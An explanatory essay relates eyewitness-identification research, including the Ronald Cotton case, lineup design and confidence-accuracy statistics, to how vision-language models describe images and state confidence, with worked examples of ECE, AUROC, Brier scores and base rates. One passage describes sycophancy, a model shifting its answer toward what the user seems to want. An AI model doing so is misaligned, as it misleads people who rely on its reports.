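# What eyewitness research teaches about trusting AI reports of images

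## Witnesses, lineups and models that describe images

Eyewitness research is the branch of forensic psychology that studies how accurately people report what they saw, and how other people's questions and procedures change those reports. Much of it concerns mistakes in criminal cases. DNA testing overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States between 1989 and 2016, and a mistaken eyewitness played a part in more than 70% of them, according to *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017). A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, now has a role similar to a witness's. People give it a photograph, scan or screenshot and ask what is there, and often how sure it is. Its answer is a visual report, meaning any statement by a person or a model about what a scene or image shows. Recipients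 have to decide how much weight to give a visual report, which is harder than a confident tone makes it seem.

### The identification of Ronald Cotton

At about three in the morning on July 29, 1984, a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her. She set out to memorize his face. In the Frontline documentary *What Jennifer Saw* (1997), she described switching on lights for a second at a time and studying him by the blue glow of her stereo. She escaped, helped the police make a composite sketch, and within days looked through photographs of six men. The police told her the attacker might or might not be among them. Wixted and Wells recount that she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton's picture, "I think this is the guy." The police told her they had thought so too.

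Thompson then viewed a live lineup of seven men. Cotton's lawyer, who was present, recalled that she wavered between number 4 and number 5, asked to see them again, and settled on 5, who was Cotton. (*Ronald Cotton*, a case history from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, places this moment at the photographs, but it also describes her asking the men to repeat phrases, which fits only a live lineup.) Afterwards an officer told her she had chosen the same man both times. At the trial in January 1985 she was certain, and the jury convicted him. At a second trial in 1987 the real attacker, Bobby Poole, sat a few yards from her, and she testified that he was not the man. DNA tests in 1995 excluded Cotton and matched Poole, who confessed. Cotton left prison on June 30, 1995, after ten and a half years.

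Thompson was honest throughout. In a 2000 newspaper article, she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked out the photograph, although she had in fact hesitated for five minutes. Between the photographs and the trial, she learned nothing new about her attacker's face, but she twice received approval from the police. Wixted and Wells therefore blame the legal system for the central mistake, because it relied on her confidence at trial and ignored her initial doubt.

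### The parts of a lineup

A suspect is someone the police believe may have committed the crime, and the culprit is the person who did. Police use lineups because the suspect may not be the culprit. A lineup places one suspect among several fillers, who are known to be innocent but look roughly like the culprit. It is called culprit-present if the suspect is guilty and culprit-absent if the suspect is innocent. The correct answer to a culprit-absent lineup is "none of them."

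| The witness picks | Culprit-present lineup | Culprit-absent lineup |
|---|---|---|
| the suspect | correct identification | false identification |
| a filler | known error | known error |
| nobody | missed culprit | correct rejection |

The police know which row they are in but not which column. They can be certain that the witness was wrong only in the middle row. Fillers also make a witness who is guessing less likely to pick the suspect. With one suspect and five fillers, the minimum under American guidelines, a witness who chooses at random picks the suspect one time in six.

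Poole was in neither the set of photographs Thompson saw nor the live lineup. The photo set contained no fillers. Tips had given the police six names, and they included all six men, so any guess would have picked a suspect. Wixted and Wells compare this to a multiple-choice test on which no answer is wrong. The live lineup had fillers, but Cotton was the only man in it whose photograph she had already seen, which gave her a second reason to find him familiar.

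The fillers in the live lineup did produce one useful piece of evidence. According to Frontline, a second woman, attacked nearby on the same night, viewed the same seven men and picked number 4, an innocent filler. Police believed that one man had committed both crimes, so her choice weakened the case against Cotton. The first jury never heard about it, so North Carolina's Supreme Court ordered a second trial, but by then she too named Cotton.

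Wells (1978), in *Applied Eyewitness*, divided the influences on a witness into two groups, and the field still uses his terms. System variables are those the justice system controls, such as who is in the lineup, what the officer says before and after, and when anyone asks about confidence. Estimator variables are those it can only estimate after the fact, such as light, distance, stress, the presence of a weapon, the length of exposure and whether witness and culprit are of the same race. Several estimator variables worked against Thompson. The room was dark, the man had a knife, and he was black while she was white, a combination in which people recognize strangers' faces less well. The police could not have changed any of that, but they could have used fillers and said nothing about her choice. Wells argued that research on system variables would generally be more useful to criminal justice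 because its findings can become rules.

The same division applies to a VLM. Someone who asks a model about security camera footage cannot change the lighting it was recorded in, but they can control how they word the question, what they reveal about the answer they expect, how many times they ask, and whether they ask in a new conversation.

### How a model produces a visual report

Most VLMs have a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model, the three components that the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for one family of open models. The encoder first cuts the image into patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers. The system then averages these lists in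 blocks of sixteen to produce 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. Tokens are the units a language model works with, and in text each one is a word or a piece of a word. Fine print or a distant face can lose detail in the averaging, before the language model receives the tokens. The connecting network then puts the visual tokens into the same numerical format as the tokens of the user's question.

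Models differ in how they process images. Qwen3-VL merges image features in groups of four and produces more tokens for larger images. Some newer systems, including a version of Gemma 4, drop the separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026).

From here on the process is the one that produces any chatbot's text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the standard formula for text alone. With the visual tokens *v* and the question *q* added, the probability of an answer made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is

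$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},v,q)$$

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. It picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, the same photograph and question can produce different answers on different runs. Each token also depends on the whole conversation so far, so an earlier answer or a user's written disapproval can change a later answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want despite the evidence, arises this way.

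A human witness usually conveys her confidence only by stating it, as a number or in words such as "very sure." A VLM's confidence can be read in three places.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) obtained it by showing a model its own answer and asking for a number from 0 to 100. Models gave no number in 4% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and test. The number is generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation that produced the answer.

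Internal confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one, so long answers score low however good they are, and researchers often adjust for length. They also need access to the token probabilities, which providers of proprietary models do not always give.

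Measuring agreement between repeated answers doesn't require such access. The questioner asks the same question several times and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. For example, if the model answers that there are four mugs on a table in seven out of ten runs, agreement is 0.7.

Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a comparison of small models, token probabilities at their best separated the two almost perfectly, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance. But token probabilities become less reliable when a model reasons step by step before answering, as many now do, according to Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) in *The Cost of Reasoning*. By the time the model reaches its answer, the reasoning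 has already implied it, so the answer's tokens are highly predictable whether or not they are correct. In their illustration, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the truth is 2, and its probability for the wrong figure rises as the reasoning nears its conclusion. Agreement across ten runs was much more reliable. They tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest commercial systems.

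### How accurate the reports are

Current models are good at this work but inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text only and some with images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86% and the best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

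Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, which suggests that many of the errors occur when the models read the image and that later reasoning does little to correct them.

These figures do not measure the error rate on ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they preferred failures that would look absurd to a person, so the exam oversamples known weak spots. On the other hand, the 96% to 98% includes the text questions, and accuracy on the images alone is probably lower. The gap between the two scores does carry over to ordinary photographs. A model that gets a question right once may well miss it on the next run or when the wording changes slightly, and a user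 who asks only once cannot notice this.

Other tests from November 2026 show that the best models now beat people on some judgments about real scenes, but that depth remains a common source of failure. In *FlowBench* (2026), which asks about the layout of scenes, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about which objects lie within a given distance, compared with 71.3% for human participants, although the model and the participants saw different subsets of the questions. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 380 failed attempts by three leading models at interactive spatial puzzles and attributed 152 of them to misjudged size, distance or position in a flat image. In a typical case, a model asked to rank glasses by how much water they held put the nearest first because it looked largest.

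### Where a model differs from a witness

Thompson's memory changed as people used it as evidence. Each viewing of Cotton's face, and each approving remark, became part of what she later remembered. Nobody could go back and examine the memory as it was on the first morning. After the DNA result she accepted that Poole was guilty, but she still told Frontline that when she thought of the attack, Cotton's was "the face I see."

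A VLM has access to the image, or at least to the visual tokens made from it, at every step of its answer. Within one conversation, a leading question or a hint of approval can contaminate what follows, much as it did with Thompson. But because an ordinary exchange leaves the underlying model unchanged, the user can open a fresh context, supply the same image and ask again. Thompson took comfort from having chosen the same man twice, but her second choice depended on her first. Answers from ten fresh contexts do not depend on one another in that way, so repetition has a value that it lacked in the Cotton case.

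They do all come from the same model, which is a disadvantage compared with human witnesses. One witness's mistake usually stays in one case, but a model's blind spot appears wherever people use that model, and different models often share it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 items covering basic visual abilities. All eight failed the same 16% of items on every run. (GPT-6 Astra, which came later and led on most of the abilities, was not among them.) Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a company's announcement of another test, includes an example that shows a shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but three models from three companies each answered no on all three attempts. Elorian picked the example to show a failure, so it doesn't indicate how common such unanimity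 is. In Burlington, by contrast, the witnesses disagreed, and the second woman's choice of number 4 gave the defense something to argue with.

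## How to measure whether confidence predicts accuracy

Jennifer Thompson identified Ronald Cotton hesitantly from a photograph and with certainty at his trial, and she was wrong both times. One case can't show how well witnesses' confidence predicts their accuracy in general, so researchers collect many reports they know to be right or wrong, record the confidence attached to each, and summarize the relation in a number. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. For almost two decades, psychologists relied on one that made witnesses' confidence look nearly useless, and a popular measure for AI models can make uninformative confidence look excellent.

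Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right and states 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to find the 100 errors because it is the same for every answer. A user with time to double-check 100 answers would have to pick them at random.

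The recipient of a report usually wants to know how likely that particular report is to be true, such as whether the man the witness picked is guilty or whether the tumor the model reported is really there. That depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing asked about is true. A model can be well calibrated overall even if most of its alarms are false.

### Three formulas and ten answers

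Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into *M* bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

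Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

For example, two models might answer the same ten questions, both getting nine right and missing the same one. Model A's stated confidence is 90% on every answer. Model B's is 80% on each correct answer and 40% on the wrong one. All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its ECE is 0. B's confidence is 20 points too low on its correct answers and 40 points too high on its wrong one, so its ECE is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22.

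The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a graph, but *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to use. Pair every correct answer with every wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties:

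$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

The *c* terms are confidences, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. Chance would produce a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Model A has nine pairs, all ties, and scores 0.5. Model B wins all nine and scores 1. Suppose another model gives confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% for its correct answers and 80% and 30% for its wrong ones. Of the six pairs, it wins four, ties one and loses one, so its AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75.

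The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j-z_j)^2$$

A lower score is better. Model A's nine correct answers contribute 0.01 each and its error contributes 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Model B's nine correct answers contribute 0.04 each and its error contributes 0.16, for an average of 0.052. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

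| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the nine correct answers | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence in the one wrong answer | 90% | 40% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.09 | 0.052 |

B is the more useful model, although its ECE is much worse, because rechecking every answer below 60% confidence would catch its only error. If the pattern held over many questions, users could also fix B's calibration by learning that its 80% answers are almost always right and relabeling the numbers. Relabeling can't help A, because A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

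ECE also changes with the number of bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model can get a deceptively good score by giving uniformly high confidence wherever accuracy is high. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy itself, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) works out. If a model always states the same confidence *q* and is right a share *a* of the time, its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). At a constant 90%, that is 0.09 if the model is right 90% of the time and 0.25 if it is right 70% of the time, even though it assigns confidence the same way in both cases. A model can therefore get a better Brier score just because it is better at the task or was given an easier test.

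Some real VLMs behave much like Model A. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a small open model with two billion parameters, on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish. The model saw each photograph clean and in 18 degraded versions, with problems such as blur, glare and poor light, and was right about 90% of the time. Its stated confidence looked better than its internal confidence on ECE (0.011 versus 0.053), but the AUROC of the stated confidence was only 0.56, barely above chance, compared with 0.95 for the internal confidence. The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near 90%, which happened to be the model's accuracy.

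A graph can also hide the problem. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, plots of accuracy against confidence for clean images looked the same for the two kinds of confidence, although their AUROCs on those answers were 0.49 and 0.92. These are small models from an older family, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, but the problem gets worse as models improve. A model that is right 97% of the time can reach an ECE of zero by stating 97% confidence for every image. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, and readers should be wary of any claim about a model's confidence that rests on ECE alone.

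### Why witnesses' confidence once looked useless

Psychologists first coded each witness's decision as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and correlated that with the witness's confidence rating. This point-biserial correlation is 0 if confidence and accuracy are unrelated and approaches 1 as the relation gets stronger. In the first studies, in the late 1970s, it was generally between 0 and 0.20, according to Wixted and Wells. These studies pooled witnesses who had picked someone from the lineup with witnesses who had rejected it. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler combined 30 experiments, looked separately at "choosers," the witnesses who picked someone, and found a correlation of 0.41.

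That is a medium to large effect by the conventions of psychology, but later papers often cited it as proof that confidence means little. Courts drew the same conclusion. In 2012 Connecticut's Supreme Court wrote that judges across the country accepted "at best a weak correlation" between a witness's confidence and accuracy.

Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed in 1996 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when calibration is perfect, because it depends on how widely the witnesses' confidence is spread. Suppose half of a group of witnesses say 60% and half say 80%, and they are right exactly 60% and 80% of the time. The correlation is only 0.22. If half instead say 10% and half say 90%, again with perfect calibration, the correlation is 0.80. This difference is misleading, because a jury could take the stated confidence at face value in both groups.

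The correlation is also poorly suited to courts, which need to judge a witness's accuracy from her confidence rather than her confidence from her accuracy. Juslin and colleagues therefore proposed plotting accuracy at each level of confidence, which produces a calibration curve. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who picked someone from a lineup with 0% to 20% confidence were right 26.6% of the time, and those with 90% to 100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time. The most confident witnesses were somewhat overconfident, but they were over three times as likely to be right as the least confident. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment were 0.32 and 0.36.

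Calibration curves count the choice of a filler as an error. From the witness's side it is one, but nobody prosecutes a filler, so a jury only ever hears about a witness who picked the suspect. In 2015 Laura Mickes introduced confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC) analysis, which leaves the fillers out. At each confidence level *c*, it computes

$$\text{suspect accuracy}_c=\frac{\text{guilty suspects chosen}_c}{\text{guilty suspects chosen}_c+\text{innocent suspects chosen}_c}$$

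The method's results differ from calibration because, if half the lineups contain the culprit, witnesses who choose at random will still be right about half the suspects they pick, so accuracy effectively starts at 50%. The method works with any ordered scale of confidence, including words, which is useful because few police departments ask for a percentage.

### The counts from a large experiment

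*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) applied this analysis to an online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells with 6,230 participants. Some participants saw simultaneous lineups, which show all six faces at once. Of these lineups, 1,390 contained the culprit and 1,383 did not. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 immediately after deciding.

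| Confidence | Guilty suspects chosen | All choices, culprit-absent lineups | Estimated innocent suspects chosen | Suspect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (90–100) | 414 | 52 | 9 | 98% |
| Medium (70–80) | 219 | 120 | 20 | 92% |
| Low (0–60) | 262 | 388 | 65 | 80% |

The number of innocent suspects is an estimate because the experiment didn't designate any. Its culprit-absent lineups consisted of six people who fitted the culprit's description. In a real case, one of the six would be the police's mistaken suspect. If the lineup is fair, so that he stands out no more than the fillers, witnesses who choose someone will pick him one time in six. Witnesses made 52 high-confidence choices from these lineups, and a sixth of 52 is about 9. The other 43 would have been fillers.

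The estimate is accurate only if the lineup is fair. Suppose the innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did, and attracted a third of the choices instead of a sixth. High-confidence accuracy would then fall from 98% to 96%, and low-confidence accuracy from 80% to 67%. Even 96% may be too high, because a strong resemblance might make witnesses more confident as well as more likely to choose him.

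The same counts show that accuracy can rise steeply with confidence even when the correlation between them is one that courts would have called weak. With confidence scored as 1, 2 or 3, the correlation among choosers is 0.45, close to the 0.41 from 1995, and the AUROC is 0.74. If every choice of an innocent person counts as an error, as on a calibration curve, choosers were right 33% of the time at low confidence, 57% at medium and 86% at high.

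The 86% is also the fairer figure to compare with a VLM's accuracy. CAC analysis gets 98% by excluding errors that the police can recognize without knowing who the culprit is. A hospital that asks a model what an X-ray shows has no such way to recognize errors. Every wrong answer looks like a possible finding, so all of them have to be counted.

### How the base rate changes the result

The 98% applies when half of all lineups contain the culprit. Experimenters choose that proportion for convenience, and police lineups may be very different. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the accuracy for any other base rate *b*:

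$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{chosen})=\frac{b\,h}{b\,h+(1-b)\,f}$$

Here *h* is the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect at the given confidence, and *f* is the chance of picking an innocent one. At high confidence, *h* is 414 ÷ 1,390, or 29.8%, and *f* is 9 ÷ 1,383, or 0.65%. If only 5% of lineups contain the culprit, the top of the fraction is 0.05 × 0.298 = 0.0149. The bottom is the same 0.0149 plus 0.95 × 0.0065 = 0.0062 for innocent suspects, so a suspect picked with high confidence has a 71% chance of being guilty.

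| Lineups that contain the culprit | High-confidence choice correct | Low-confidence choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% | 97% |
| 50% | 98% | 80% |
| 35% | 96% | 68% |
| 5% | 71% | 17% |
| 1% | 32% | 4% |

The witnesses are equally good in every row, and the ratio of *h* to *f*, which measures the strength of the evidence, stays fixed. A high-confidence choice is about 46 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, and a low-confidence choice is about 4 times as likely. (The 46 is approximate because it is based on only 52 choices from culprit-absent lineups.) After a choice, guilt is more likely than innocence only if the ratio exceeds the odds of innocence before the lineup. At a base rate of 5% those odds are 19 to 1, so a high-confidence choice makes guilt more likely than innocence, but a low-confidence choice does not.

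Confidence matters most when guilty suspects are rare. If 90% of suspects are guilty, a hesitant identification is almost as reliable as a certain one, but only because the police have nearly always found the right person already.

The 35% row comes from a field study in Houston. Wixted and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the study's lineups and estimated that 35% of them contained the culprit. Wixted and Mickes know of no other quantitative estimate for any real jurisdiction. The figure will vary with how much evidence detectives want before they put someone in a lineup. Wixted and Wells cite a national survey in which more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence of guilt. They also cite a study of 306 lineups in northern California, in which the police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence in another 30%. If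 a department asks for more evidence first, it raises the base rate and makes every later identification more trustworthy, even if the witnesses are no better. Because departments can control the base rate in this way, Wixted and Wells count it as a system variable.

### Screening images for rare events

People often use image models to look for targets that appear in far fewer than 5% of images. A screening system may search thousands of scans for a few cancers, or hours of video for a weapon. Developers often test such systems on balanced sets, in which half the images contain the target, because rare cases are hard to collect and a balanced set makes good use of the few they have.

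Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" for 95% of the images that contain the target and "no" for 95% of those that don't, and reports 95% confidence in every answer. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated, and 95% of its "yes" answers are correct. A hospital then runs it on 10,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease. The model answers "yes" for 95 of those 100, but also for 495 of the 9,900 healthy scans, so only 95 of its 590 "yes" answers, or 16%, are correct. Yet it has answered correctly on 9,500 of the 10,000 scans, so its overall accuracy is still 95% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is still zero. The many correct "no" answers hide the fact that most "yes" answers are wrong. Anyone checking such a model should compute accuracy separately for the answers that will trigger action.

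A model's calibration is specific to a particular mix of cases. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that a model calibrated on one mix is unlikely to stay calibrated on another. It calls the change "label shift" when only the proportions change and each kind of image looks the same as before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error generally grew as the proportions in use differed more from those in development.

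Under pure label shift, a user who knows the new base rate can correct the model's confidence by multiplying its odds for the target by the target's odds in the new setting, then dividing by the target's odds in the test set. The hospital model's 95% is odds of 19 to 1. The test odds were 1 to 1 and the hospital's are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 19 to 99, which is the same 16%. In the 2023 study, a more elaborate adjustment based on prevalence was the only method compared that kept calibration consistently good. Neither adjustment helps if the new images also look different, for example because the hospital uses another scanner.

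Good discrimination doesn't remove the problem either. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's esophagus, a condition doctors check regularly because a small fraction of patients develop cancer. Eleven teams submitted image classifiers, which are more specialized than VLMs, and the organizers scored them at a realistic ratio of 100 normal images to each abnormal one. Several systems ranked abnormal images above normal ones well. But when the systems were set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, the share of alarms that were real was low for most of them. At that ratio and detection rate, a system can raise false alarms on no more than 0.9% of normal images if at least half its alarms are to be real.

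Guns on school cameras are rarer still. On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software, an object detector rather than a VLM, raised an alert outside Kenwood High School in Maryland about a student who had been eating Doritos. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Officials canceled the alert within two minutes, but the principal passed on the original image, and according to the complaint police held four teenagers at gunpoint. The state's inspector general for education found that human reviewers had screened out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the county's schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so this doesn't mean the software was wrong 99%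 of the time.

A confidence score of 90% can be correctly calibrated on a balanced test, where half the objects are guns, and still be far too high in use. On that test, the score means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a gun. If only one in every thousand objects the system examines in use is a gun, the same score, corrected for the base rate, means a chance of just under 1%.

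## When a witness's first statement of confidence can be trusted

In the online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, 98% of the suspects whom witnesses picked with high confidence were guilty. Jennifer Thompson was certain at trial, and she was wrong. Wixted and Wells explain the difference by timing. The participants stated their confidence right after their first look at a fair lineup, while Thompson testified after repeated viewings and police approval. Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's first statement of confidence is good evidence of accuracy and that later ones are not. Their argument has three premises:

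1. On a first test of memory, the culprit's face usually produces a stronger memory signal than an innocent person's face does.
2. The witness's confidence reflects the strength of that signal.
3. Nothing else has changed the witness's confidence before someone records it.

If all three are true, a witness who is highly confident on the first test has probably picked the culprit. Loftus and Greenspan (2017) wrote in their commentary, *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, that the partnership behind this claim would surprise many colleagues who had watched the two men argue.

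### The signal-detection model

The first two premises come from signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to describe decisions based on uncertain evidence. In this theory, each face in a lineup produces a memory signal, a number for how well the face matches the witness's memory of the culprit. Signals vary across witnesses and faces. Guilty suspects produce higher signals on average than innocent people, but the two distributions overlap.

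The witness takes the face with the strongest signal and compares that signal with a set of thresholds. If it falls below the lowest threshold, she picks nobody. If it passes the lowest, she picks that face, and the highest threshold it passes determines how confident she is. In a simplified version that judges one face at a time, with equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, accuracy at high confidence is

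$$\frac{P(s_G>c_{\text{high}})}{P(s_G>c_{\text{high}})+P(s_I>c_{\text{high}})}$$

Here *s*_G is the signal from a guilty suspect, *s*_I is the signal from an innocent one, and *c*_high is the threshold for high confidence. Wixted and Wells illustrate the model with these percentages, from which the last column follows:

| Confidence | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Accuracy |
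|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37% | 2% | 95% |
| Medium | 13% | 4% | 76% |
| Low | 13% | 9% | 59% |

A witness's accuracy rises with confidence because an innocent person's face rarely produces a very strong sense of recognition, while the culprit's face often does. Innocent and guilty faces produce a weak sense of recognition almost equally often.

The model doesn't explain why people attach high confidence to strong signals. Wixted and Wells suggest that people learn this in everyday life, where a strong feeling of recognition usually turns out to be right. The prediction fails if confidence comes from something other than the memory signal. A witness who overhears that someone else picked the same man has a new reason to be confident, but her memory signal is no stronger.

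### What the pristine conditions protect

Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to lineups that meet five conditions, which they call pristine. They compare a lineup to an experiment that tests the police's hypothesis about who committed the crime, so several of the conditions resemble ordinary laboratory precautions.

| Condition | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| One suspect, with fillers in every other place | A guess that is certain to land on a suspect |
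| A suspect who does not stand out | An innocent suspect who seems more familiar than the fillers |
| A warning that the culprit may be absent | A witness who feels obliged to pick someone |
| Blind administration, by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is | Hints before the choice and approval after it |
| Confidence recorded at once | Later events that change how sure the witness feels |

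The test must also be the witness's first, because seeing a suspect again makes his face more familiar whether or not he is guilty. Fair fillers support the first premise, and blind administration and an immediate record support the third. No condition ensures the second, because police can protect a witness's confidence from outside influence but can't make it reflect her memory.

Most of the evidence comes from mock crimes, in which participants watch a staged theft or similar event and then view a lineup. Wixted and Wells combined 15 experiments that rated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and were designed to be fair. Suspects chosen with 90% to 100% confidence were guilty 97.1% of the time on average, with individual experiments ranging from 94.2% to 99.7%. Suspects chosen with 0% to 20% confidence were guilty 63.7% of the time, with a much wider range, from 37.5% to 83.3%.

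In 2013 the Dutch police handbook told officers not to ask witnesses how confident they were, on the grounds that the answer was useless. Three experiments using Dutch procedures had found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy. Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues (2023), in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure*, showed 293 people a film of a wallet theft and then an eight-person lineup under the same procedures. Confidence was strongly related to accuracy among those who picked someone, but only weakly among those who rejected the lineup. The earlier experiments had pooled these groups, and two of the experiments were probably too small to detect the effect.

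### The Houston field study

Participants in a mock crime know that nobody will go to prison because of their choice. Between January and December 2013, the robbery division of the Houston Police Department collected results from real witnesses, who viewed 348 photo lineups of six people each. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the officers in charge did not know which photograph showed the suspect. Witnesses who picked someone rated their confidence as "positive," "strong tentative" or "weak tentative." Wixted and Mickes give the counts, combined here for lineups that showed all six photographs at once and lineups that showed them one at a time:

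| Confidence | Suspects chosen | Fillers chosen | Fillers ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 3 |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 7 |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 11 |

In the other 130 lineups the witness picked nobody.

Nobody knows which of these suspects were guilty, but the filler choices let us estimate how many were. When the suspect in a fair six-person lineup is innocent, witnesses should pick a filler about five times as often as they pick the suspect. Witnesses made 17 high-confidence filler choices, so they probably also picked about three innocent suspects with high confidence. That leaves about 68 of the 71 suspects guilty, or 96%. The true share may be slightly higher, because some of those filler choices came from lineups that contained the culprit.

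The same subtraction at every confidence level leaves about 93 guilty suspects chosen, or 27% of all lineups. The base rate is higher, because witnesses also missed some guilty suspects. To estimate how many, researchers fitted the signal-detection model to the counts at all confidence levels at once. Of the 93 choices, 68 came with high confidence, which suggests that witnesses remembered the guilty suspects well and missed few of them. If the lineups had contained many guilty suspects whom witnesses remembered poorly, most of the 93 choices would have come with low or medium confidence, and many more guilty suspects would have gone unrecognized. Using the fitted model, the researchers estimated that 35% of the lineups contained a guilty suspect.

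Wixted and Wells report that, with that model, high-confidence accuracy was about 97% and low-confidence accuracy was closer to 50%. Wixted and Mickes also report about 97% for high confidence when they assume a base rate of 50%, an assumption that makes the result comparable with laboratory studies.

Wixted and Mickes tested the method on data from the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, where it is known which lineups contained the culprit. They hid this information and used the model to estimate the share of lineups that did. It estimated 45% where the true share was 50%, and 60% where it was 61%. When they mixed the data so that 35% of lineups contained the culprit, the estimates were 32% and 37%. Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, also found that the procedure worked well when conditions matched recommended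 practice.

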